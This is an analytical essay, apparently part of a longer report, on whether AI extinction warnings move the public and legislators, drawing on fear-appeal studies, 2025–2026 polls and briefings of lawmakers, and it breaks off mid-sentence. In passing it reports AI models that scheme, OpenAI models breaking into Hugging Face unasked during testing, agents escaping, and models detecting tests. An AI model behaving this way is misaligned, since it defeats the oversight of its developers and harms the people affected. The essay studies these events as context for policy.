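A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal and colleagues shows why efficacy matters. They gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening booklets made students more inclined to say they would get an injection, but didn't make them more likely to get one. Students were more likely to go if they also received a campus map with the health centre circled and advice on fitting a visit into the week. About 28% of those students got the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet. None of the students who received the instructions without a booklet went, so some fear seems to have been necessary.

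### Does fear work without a remedy?

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a random person who got the frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effect was roughly twice as large (about 0.4 against 0.2) when the message told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. Fear also worked better for one-off actions, such as a vaccination, than for things people have to keep doing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which it backfired.

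Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had been less optimistic in 2013. They objected that most studies measured what people said they would do, or didn't vary threat and efficacy separately, so they kept only the very few experiments that varied both and measured actual behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low.

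The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Leaving the remedy out of a message is different from warning about a danger that has no known remedy. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help, but hardly anyone knows what they could do about a superintelligence. The smaller effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without a remedy therefore probably overstates what an extinction warning can do by itself.

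The one-sentence statement of 2023 on AI extinction risk names no measure for reducing the risk, so an ordinary reader has no reason to feel that acting would help.

### Gloom about the climate

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2024. They tested 11 kinds of climate message, including a deliberately gloomy one, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate post on social media. They could also get real trees planted by doing the tedious task of picking out numbers on a screen.

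The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share by about 12%, the most of the 11 messages. But people who read it earned fewer trees than the control group, and none of the messages increased the number of trees. Other messages produced the largest increases in belief (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%).

Several of the other messages also reduced tree planting, so the drop may not mean that gloom made people give up. People may have been less willing to do a dull task after spending time on any message. The experiment does show that a message's reach can be a misleading measure of its success. This applies to Coxon's resignation post, which spread further than almost any other AI warning.

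### Eighteen messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings haven't mobilised the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

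The first reason is doubtful. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs when they think about death. Twenty-one laboratories repeated a standard experiment on this theory and found no effect. The theory also fits badly with Tannenbaum's results, since many health warnings mention death and those warnings didn't backfire.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs came first, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

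The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to influence policy. The Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* describes their goal as "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI's risks. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to perform badly. But their summary overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The detailed results rank it worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

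A ranking also can't show whether a message works. Respondents had to rate some of the 18 messages as more compelling than others, even if they found all of them moving or all of them dull. Three messages are a small sample of what one could say about a theme. A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, so a better-written warning about extinction might have done better.

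Most importantly, nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Witte's terms, these people had found a private remedy, so the most popular theme might lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

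The researchers also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so the danger wasn't abstract to them. If that is right, extinction warnings should work better once AI has done something alarming that people can picture. The test took place about nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

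### An evening at Harvard

People who hear the argument for AI extinction risk at length can change their estimate of that risk within about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions afterwards.

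About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after survey answers for 89 of them. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

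The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey, though the survey question didn't assume unimpeded development. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study, so some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him, even anonymously.

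The share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no question about whether respondents planned to act on the risk.

### Polls before and after September 2026

After the warnings of September 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. But similar headlines had appeared a year earlier, when Android Central (2025) reported that most of the 1,770 adults Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed in October 2025 thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least a tenth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.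 The two aren't strictly contradictory, but many people had probably not thought much about the question before a pollster asked.

The questions vary a great deal between polls. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* gives results from the summer of 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument from shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Two polls followed Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one for Politico, and the other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

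| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | How concerned people were about "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Most said somewhat or very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| The Express Tribune, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate, including 17% who said "almost certain" |
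| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | How concerned people were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The 27% in June and the 63% in September do not show a surge, because a person who puts the chance at 10% could call that a moderate risk and still deny that extinction is likely. Comparing the figures this way would also imply that fear roughly halved between October 2025 and June 2026. "Concerned" is even vaguer, because people can be concerned about something very unlikely if it would be bad enough.

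In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Later polls repeated the question. The share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). So the extinction statement of May 2023 did not produce a lasting rise in concern, despite its famous signatories.

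Concern then grew among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the warnings alone had caused the rise, we would expect concern to have grown among conservatives too. President Trump was promoting AI and playing down the danger, so people may have been following him or reacting against him. The divide was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of people who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

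Some of the discontent also came before Coxon's post. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

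Fear probably did rise in 2026, at least among liberals, but the polls can't show that the warnings caused it, because the public heard about frightening events and warnings about them at almost the same time. The escapes by AI agents happened that summer, and in September Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, with support from Altman and Elon Musk.

### From belief to action

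Trippenbach and colleagues claim that extinction warnings don't mobilise people. To see whether the 2026 polls contradict this, we have to distinguish between a warning's possible effects on people's beliefs, concern, support for policies and behaviour.

The polls count against the idea that people dismiss the warnings to protect themselves. In Politico's poll, only 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, and 26% thought they are marketing their products. People can believe these warnings without trusting the companies, since in a Quinnipiac University poll 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

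However, people who worry about human survival may fear human misuse of AI more than a rogue AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. But much of this support existed before Coxon resigned. Kestin and Soares cite a national poll from July 2023 in which 70% of voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. In August 2026, 59% of respondents to a Rutgers University poll said AI should be strictly regulated.

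Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore accurately cite very different levels of public support, 48% or 30%.

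By October, people seemed to care about control of AI as much as about jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the message test a year earlier, jobs did much better than existential risk. Public opinion may have changed, but the poll also let respondents call everything important, whereas people in the message test had to choose.

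The best evidence on whether believing in AI extinction leads people to act comes from The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters. Believing in extinction made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and that 25% thought so without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else.

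Witte's model would predict this for a threat without an obvious remedy, though there are other explanations. Some people may say "likely" to a pollster without much conviction, and others may expect extinction to happen long after they die. The poll also came before the summer's break-in and September's warnings. Jain thinks opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans.

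The September polls measured belief, concern and support rather than action, so they don't refute the 2025 claim, but they do make its psychological explanation less convincing. People seem able to hear that AI might kill everyone and believe it. They may lack a reason to think that they, or their government, could prevent it.

Researchers could easily test whether a specific request makes a warning about AI extinction more effective. They could give one group the warning, a second group the same warning with a named bill and a representative's phone number, and a third group only the bill and the number, then count the calls each group makes. Leventhal did much the same with tetanus injections sixty years ago. Until someone runs the experiment for AI, campaigners who add a specific request to a warning are relying almost entirely on health research, where the evidence is decent.

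If the 17% who Politico reported thought human extinction "almost certain" meant it literally, a bill might seem pointless to them, and a louder warning would make this worse. But legislators, unlike frightened voters, can write the bill. Experiments on the public can't show how legislators respond, though polls do affect their incentives. In September a senator could read that 86% of Americans wanted safety standards and still doubt that many of them would vote against a senator who ignored the issue.

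## How legislators respond to experts, stories and briefings

Legislators can act on a warning in ways voters can't, but they have little time to judge whether they should. Most British MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez (2025) describes these offices in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, based on her work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and she estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks.

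The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions, in 1995. A team at the Government Accountability Office took on part of that work in 2019 and has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, called the team "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

People who want to warn politicians about extinction compete for their time with many others, including companies keen to meet them. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Part of this difference is expected, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers.

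### Emails to 7,300 offices

The largest experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics.

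*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

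Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and a story raised it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the background email, a 34% rise would bring the figure to 13.4%. In each party, the ethical and economic versions did equally well.

The researchers measured engagement, but not whether anyone changed their mind about a bill, and an aide can click on a link and close the page two seconds later. The background email also gave offices little to click on, so some of the increase may come from offering anything of substance about AI. None of the emails was about extinction. Williams's arrest had already happened and anyone could look it up, so the success of the ethical emails doesn't show how legislators would respond to a warning about a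 superintelligence that nobody has built.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, although the others probably needed the information more. Offices in states that had not passed a law on AI were also more likely to engage. Many more states have passed such laws since 2021, so the same emails might attract less interest now.

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment. When the email included what maltreatment cost the legislator's own state, 22.8% of offices opened the first message, compared with 18.5% when it gave national figures without costs. The increase came entirely from Democrats. Although more offices opened the email, the cost figures didn't make legislators more likely to open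 the attached policy brief or ask to consult the researchers. The researchers had also assigned whole states, rather than individual legislators, to each version of the email, and the difference in opening rates was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for this.

### When a story doesn't help

Campaigners often advise each other to tell legislators a story about one person or family. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested this advice on 623 state legislators in late 2019. Some read about a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable childcare for their two young children. Others read a plain argument for the same policies, a combination of the two, or nothing.

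Legislators who read the story were less willing than those who read nothing to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask for a brief on them, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (P = 0.044). They also agreed more with arguments against the policies, by 0.42 points. Their support for the policies was 0.27 points lower, but that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.21). The study is fair evidence that the story did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. Only about 8% of invited legislators were in the analysis, and Republicans were less likely to take part.

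The same story had increased support among the general public. Winett and colleagues suggest that many legislators had already dealt with childcare bills and taken positions on them. Legislators also use stories to promote their own bills, so they may be more suspicious of other people's. AI was new to most state legislators in 2021 but is much less so now, so they may resist a story about it more than they did in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

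Legislators may also respond better to a sender's own story than to someone else's. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports five randomised trials of emails about drug and alcohol problems. In the first two, legislators' offices were more likely to click on a fact sheet if the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. In later trials, telling somebody else's story didn't help and sometimes reduced engagement. The researchers suspect that it seemed inauthentic. If this applies to AI, a former employee such as Jacob Coxon will get more engagement by describing what he saw at Anthropic than a campaigner will by describing it for him. The trials again measured only opens, replies and clicks, from legislators who already took an interest in the subject.

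### Who gives the briefing

Some field experiments have measured whether legislators publicly support a bill, which is closer to what campaigners want. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) reports one from a southern state legislature, where a staffer for a veterans' affairs caucus gave legislators private briefings on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were 60% more likely to support a bill if they had been briefed on it. One briefing pointed out a flaw in how a bill was written, and legislators who heard it were less likely to co-sponsor the bill or vote for it, so they were responding to what the staffer told them and not merely to the attention.

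According to *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview with Zelizer, he gave the briefings himself, to about 75 legislators. He also found that the effect could spread to colleagues who shared an office with someone he had briefed.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two states. In one, a citizen advocate who lobbied legislators about veterans' bills had no detectable effect on their support, whereas a legislative staffer who gave the same information to other legislators raised support for a bill by about 4 percentage points. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former intern in the legislature who knew many members, and he met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

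In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators a year and asked them to post on Twitter in support of education spending. The lobbyists' research had no detectable effect either, and in the last experiment no legislator posted.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust non-partisan staff more than they trust outsiders with a cause. Only one person played each part in the veterans' experiment, so the staffer may simply have been more persuasive than the advocate. But their conclusion fits what legislators said in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a set of interviews about health policy. All the participants wanted more independent research agencies, and one wished their ideas for bills came from evidence rather than lobbyists.

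Outsiders can have some influence on legislators. Camp and colleagues cite one experiment in which lobbying changed legislators' positions only if the lobbyist took a member of their staff to dinner, and another in which calls from constituents seemed to work better than calls from an interest group. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a randomised trial that connected researchers with US congressional offices, mostly to help with policy on children. These connections affected how legislation used research, so a continuing relationship may achieve more than a single email.

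None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest that a legislator will give more weight to a warning from an in-house adviser than to the same warning from Anthropic or a campaign group. This is one reason it matters who pays for the AI fellows in congressional offices.

### How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians

ControlAI is the kind of outsider that did badly in those experiments. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She had no contacts in Parliament when she started and mostly wrote to people who had never heard of her.

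She avoids opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener would ask how, and she doesn't think a policy adviser from a campaign group has the authority to answer convincingly. Instead she shows the listener the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the list of people who signed it. She then says that she was surprised too, and that she asked herself what was worrying the signatories.

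She starts by explaining how developers make AI. Many parliamentarians assume that if a system deceives people, an engineer must have programmed it to, so she tells them that AI is "grown, not built". She explains that a system doesn't have to be conscious or evil to scheme, and describes an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which some models schemed. She also points out that companies must show that bridges, drugs and aircraft are safe before the public uses them.

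Some parliamentarians object that company heads are exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that the warnings also come from scientists such as Bengio and Hinton (Hinton left Google to speak freely) and from employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. Her reply is a good answer to the objection about motive, though it doesn't show that the warnings are right. A parliamentarian who sees only the list of signatories won't learn how many experts think the danger is small.

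The meeting ends with a request to publicly support ControlAI's campaign statement, which about a third of the parliamentarians have done. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

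Parliamentary staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed such a statement by February 2026. That disproves the warning, even without a control group. However, the statement's sentence about extinction only describes what other people have said, so a signatory can think extinction very unlikely without contradicting it. The government had also already promised the regulation that the statement called for, which made signing fairly safe for Labour MPs.

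### What the signatures can't show

We can't tell from the success rate how many parliamentarians signed because of the briefing. People who agree to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are probably more worried about them than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have signed if they had just been emailed the statement. To measure the effect of the briefings, ControlAI would have had to choose at random whom to brief and compare them with everyone else, as Zelizer did.

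Even if the briefings worked, we couldn't tell which part was responsible, because García Martínez also brought newspaper articles and opinion polls, followed up persistently and tried to be good company. She now advises colleagues to accept when an MP offers to fetch them a coffee, even if the queue is long, because visitors in a hurry can seem like salespeople.

Later results have the same problem. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, and lgonza reports that about 48.5% of parliamentarians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The rate may have risen from one in three because ControlAI improved its pitch or because more colleagues had already signed. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing her to others. She also credits events outside her control, such as the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI's progress.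 ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, so a 48.5% success rate would account for only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The rest probably came from people who signed without a meeting or before one.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judges it among the fastest for its size. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, whereas ControlAI gained about 94. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI did in 16 months. It had famous supporters and a popular cause. The campaigns also asked for very different things, and the comparison's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they acknowledge.

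### In Congress, and after the signature

ControlAI began briefing US congressional offices in 2025. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes that it had briefed more than 90 of them by March 2026, and according to lgonza, it had met 18 members of Congress in person by May. That is a respectable number of meetings for roughly one full-time employee. Meetings with staff may be fairly easy to get, though. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 that Orpheus had in two months of 2023.

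ControlAI has no American figure comparable to the one in three in Britain. It counts its briefings and the messages constituents send through its website, but not the members of Congress who have publicly taken its side. Most of the briefings were for staff, who can't commit the members they work for. ControlAI also wants much more from Congress than the British statement asked for, namely a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

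A clear request seems to help people who are already worried. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since brought up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. Warnings to the public raise the same problem of efficacy, but a legislator can do more, such as put a question to a minister, speak in a debate or propose an amendment.

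But a request doesn't persuade anyone by itself, as the college lobbyists found when they asked for a tweet. People may also agree to a small request and refuse a larger one. García Martínez told readers in a 2025 question-and-answer session that ControlAI wanted a new regulator, licences for the most powerful models and a power to prohibit superintelligence. The statement mentions none of these, so we can't assume its signatories support them.

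An amendment from March 2026 was a tougher test of MPs' support, as it would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, while about 46 had signed the statement by that May. MPs often support an amendment without co-sponsoring it, but the gap is a reason not to treat a signature as a promise to vote for a law.

### Whether to begin with extinction

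People who want governments to act disagree about how openly to talk about extinction. Nate Soares argued for candour in his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief and then treat it as embarrassing. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger and included superintelligence wiping out humanity.

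Another reason for candour is that a mild warning may produce the wrong law, such as one that deals only with misuse. Candour also protects trust, because an official who later learns that an adviser hid their real concern may wonder what else the adviser left out. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz credits Jack Clark of Anthropic with telling a House committee many helpful things in June 2025, but criticises him for repeatedly emphasising lesser concerns.

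Another witness at that hearing, Mark Beall, was blunter about superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson as saying the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Like the dinner and ControlAI's signatures, this is evidence that politicians will listen to a plain warning, but not that they will act on it or that another approach would have done worse.

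Other advocates prefer to start with nearer, better-documented dangers. Legislators can check these and probably care about some of them already. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy use at a House roundtable on AI in April 2026. An advocate who answers such concerns well may get a hearing for one that sounds stranger, such as extinction.

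The evidence for this approach is also mostly anecdotal. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* describes following up with a legislator's office after one earlier meeting. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, sending the office good reporting on the break-in led to a meeting with the aide responsible for AI, which covered existential risk in more depth. The public also found jobs and children more compelling than extinction in the 2025 message test, but the childcare study shows that legislators don't always respond as the public does.

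The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because advocates can begin with a documented incident and still be candid about extinction. García Martínez, who insists on keeping the word "extinction", also warns that talk of AI escaping its developers' control can seem abrupt without preparation. The Hugging Face break-in gives advocates a real example to start from. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for colleagues that combined both approaches. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* lists Hinton as a speaker, along with Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in.

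Talking to a senator only about deepfakes seems wrong when the real reason for the visit is a belief that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Being candid also means telling the senator that the 10% is a personal estimate and that many experts put the chance far lower.

ControlAI could test which opening works better by starting half its briefings, chosen at random, with the extinction statement and the other half with the Hugging Face break-in. If one opening persuaded 50% of legislators to sign and the other 35%, about 170 briefings of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ControlAI had already briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, so a test of that size is feasible. If the real difference were only five percentage points, the test would need almost 1,500 briefings of each kind, and the total would be about twice the number of MPs and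 peers.

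## How the choice of frame steers policy

The opening words of a briefing can also influence which part of government handles the problem. Suppose a company's newest model copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control, and its engineers can't find all the copies. The prime minister wants a one-page note on what would happen if a much more capable model did the same. An adviser could write the note in at least five ways without lying.

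| The adviser describes it as | Who takes charge | Evidence they ask for | Remedy that seems natural | What people may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step towards human extinction | The head of government and the foreign ministry | Expert forecasts and arguments about future systems | An international agreement to slow or stop development | Smaller failures, and what each ministry should do now |
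| A catastrophe with a named pathway, such as an AI agent disabling hospital computers | The agency for that pathway, here cyber security | Tests of whether models can do it | Tests before release, and better-defended hospitals | Pathways nobody has thought of |
| A threat to national security | Defence ministry and intelligence agencies | Secret tests, and intelligence about enemies | Controls on who can get the model | Public scrutiny, and accidents at friendly companies |
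| A race with a rival state | The leader's office, with the trade, energy and defence ministries | Comparisons of the two countries' chips and models | Subsidies, power stations and fewer rules | The winner could lose control too |
| A faulty product | A consumer or trade regulator, and the courts | Incident reports and repeatable tests | Standards, recalls and compensation | Failures before the product is on sale, or that no recall can fix |

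Countries divide these jobs differently, so the table is only a rough guide. Pandemics and nuclear war, which the 2023 extinction statement listed alongside AI, already have ministries, budgets and treaties. Hardly any government has an office for preventing extinction, so the subject tends to go to heads of government, who discuss it at summits.

A warning that names a specific pathway to catastrophe gives a particular agency something to do. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the break-in at Hugging Face was alarming mainly because nobody had asked for it, and a test of ability can't show whether a model hacks only when asked or whenever hacking would help.

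Officials can notice this gap and still argue from the same pathway. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October letter from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. The senators cited cyber threats, but asked for mandatory standards and for tests directly relevant to loss of control, which would check whether models evade the closed environments meant to contain them.

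National security officials are used to planning for things that haven't happened yet, while a product regulator would more likely wait for a record of accidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) treats loss of control as a security emergency and recommends scenario analysis, in which planners write out how a crisis might unfold and check whether the government would detect it and respond in time.

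Product safety has the advantage of being familiar. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. The comparison works less well for loss of control because some models, unlike cars, can detect when they are being tested. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

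### Securitisation

Securitisation is political scientists' term for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) takes the theory from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In this theory, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the existence of something people value, such as the nation, and that it is too urgent for normal politics. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that this succeeds only if the audience accepts the threat and tolerates the exceptional measures. The theory applies whether the threat is a real invasion or a false rumour.

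*High vs. Low AGI* argues that abstract AI threats are easier to securitise (to present as dangers that justify emergency measures) than familiar uses of AI, because people have no everyday experience that contradicts them. The September 2026 polls only partly support this, because Americans accepted the threat more readily than they accepted a pause.

The main gain from securitisation is speed. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their most powerful models without a vote in Congress. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. But the next president can revoke an executive order without Congress, as President Trump did with Biden's on his first day in office. He would need Congress or a court to get rid of New York's law.

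Secrecy is the most obvious drawback, and it grew in Washington during 2026. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its reports on leading models. The voluntary testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents.

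Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into banks would help criminals. But that isn't a reason to hide who runs the tests or what happens when a model fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify. Secrecy can also make people suspicious, as it did with the WHO in 2009.

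Securitisation can also shut people out of the debate. If only officials with security clearance can see the evidence, legislators and sceptical scientists can't question or correct it. This is a particular problem for AI, because much of the disagreement is over whether the evidence supports the alarm. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics where possible.

### Warnings that start races

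People who warn about AI usually make two claims: that it will be enormously powerful, and that its makers may lose control of it. A government that believes only the claim about power has a reason to build the technology before anyone else does. Even a government that believes both may decide to race. Suppose it compares two expected losses:

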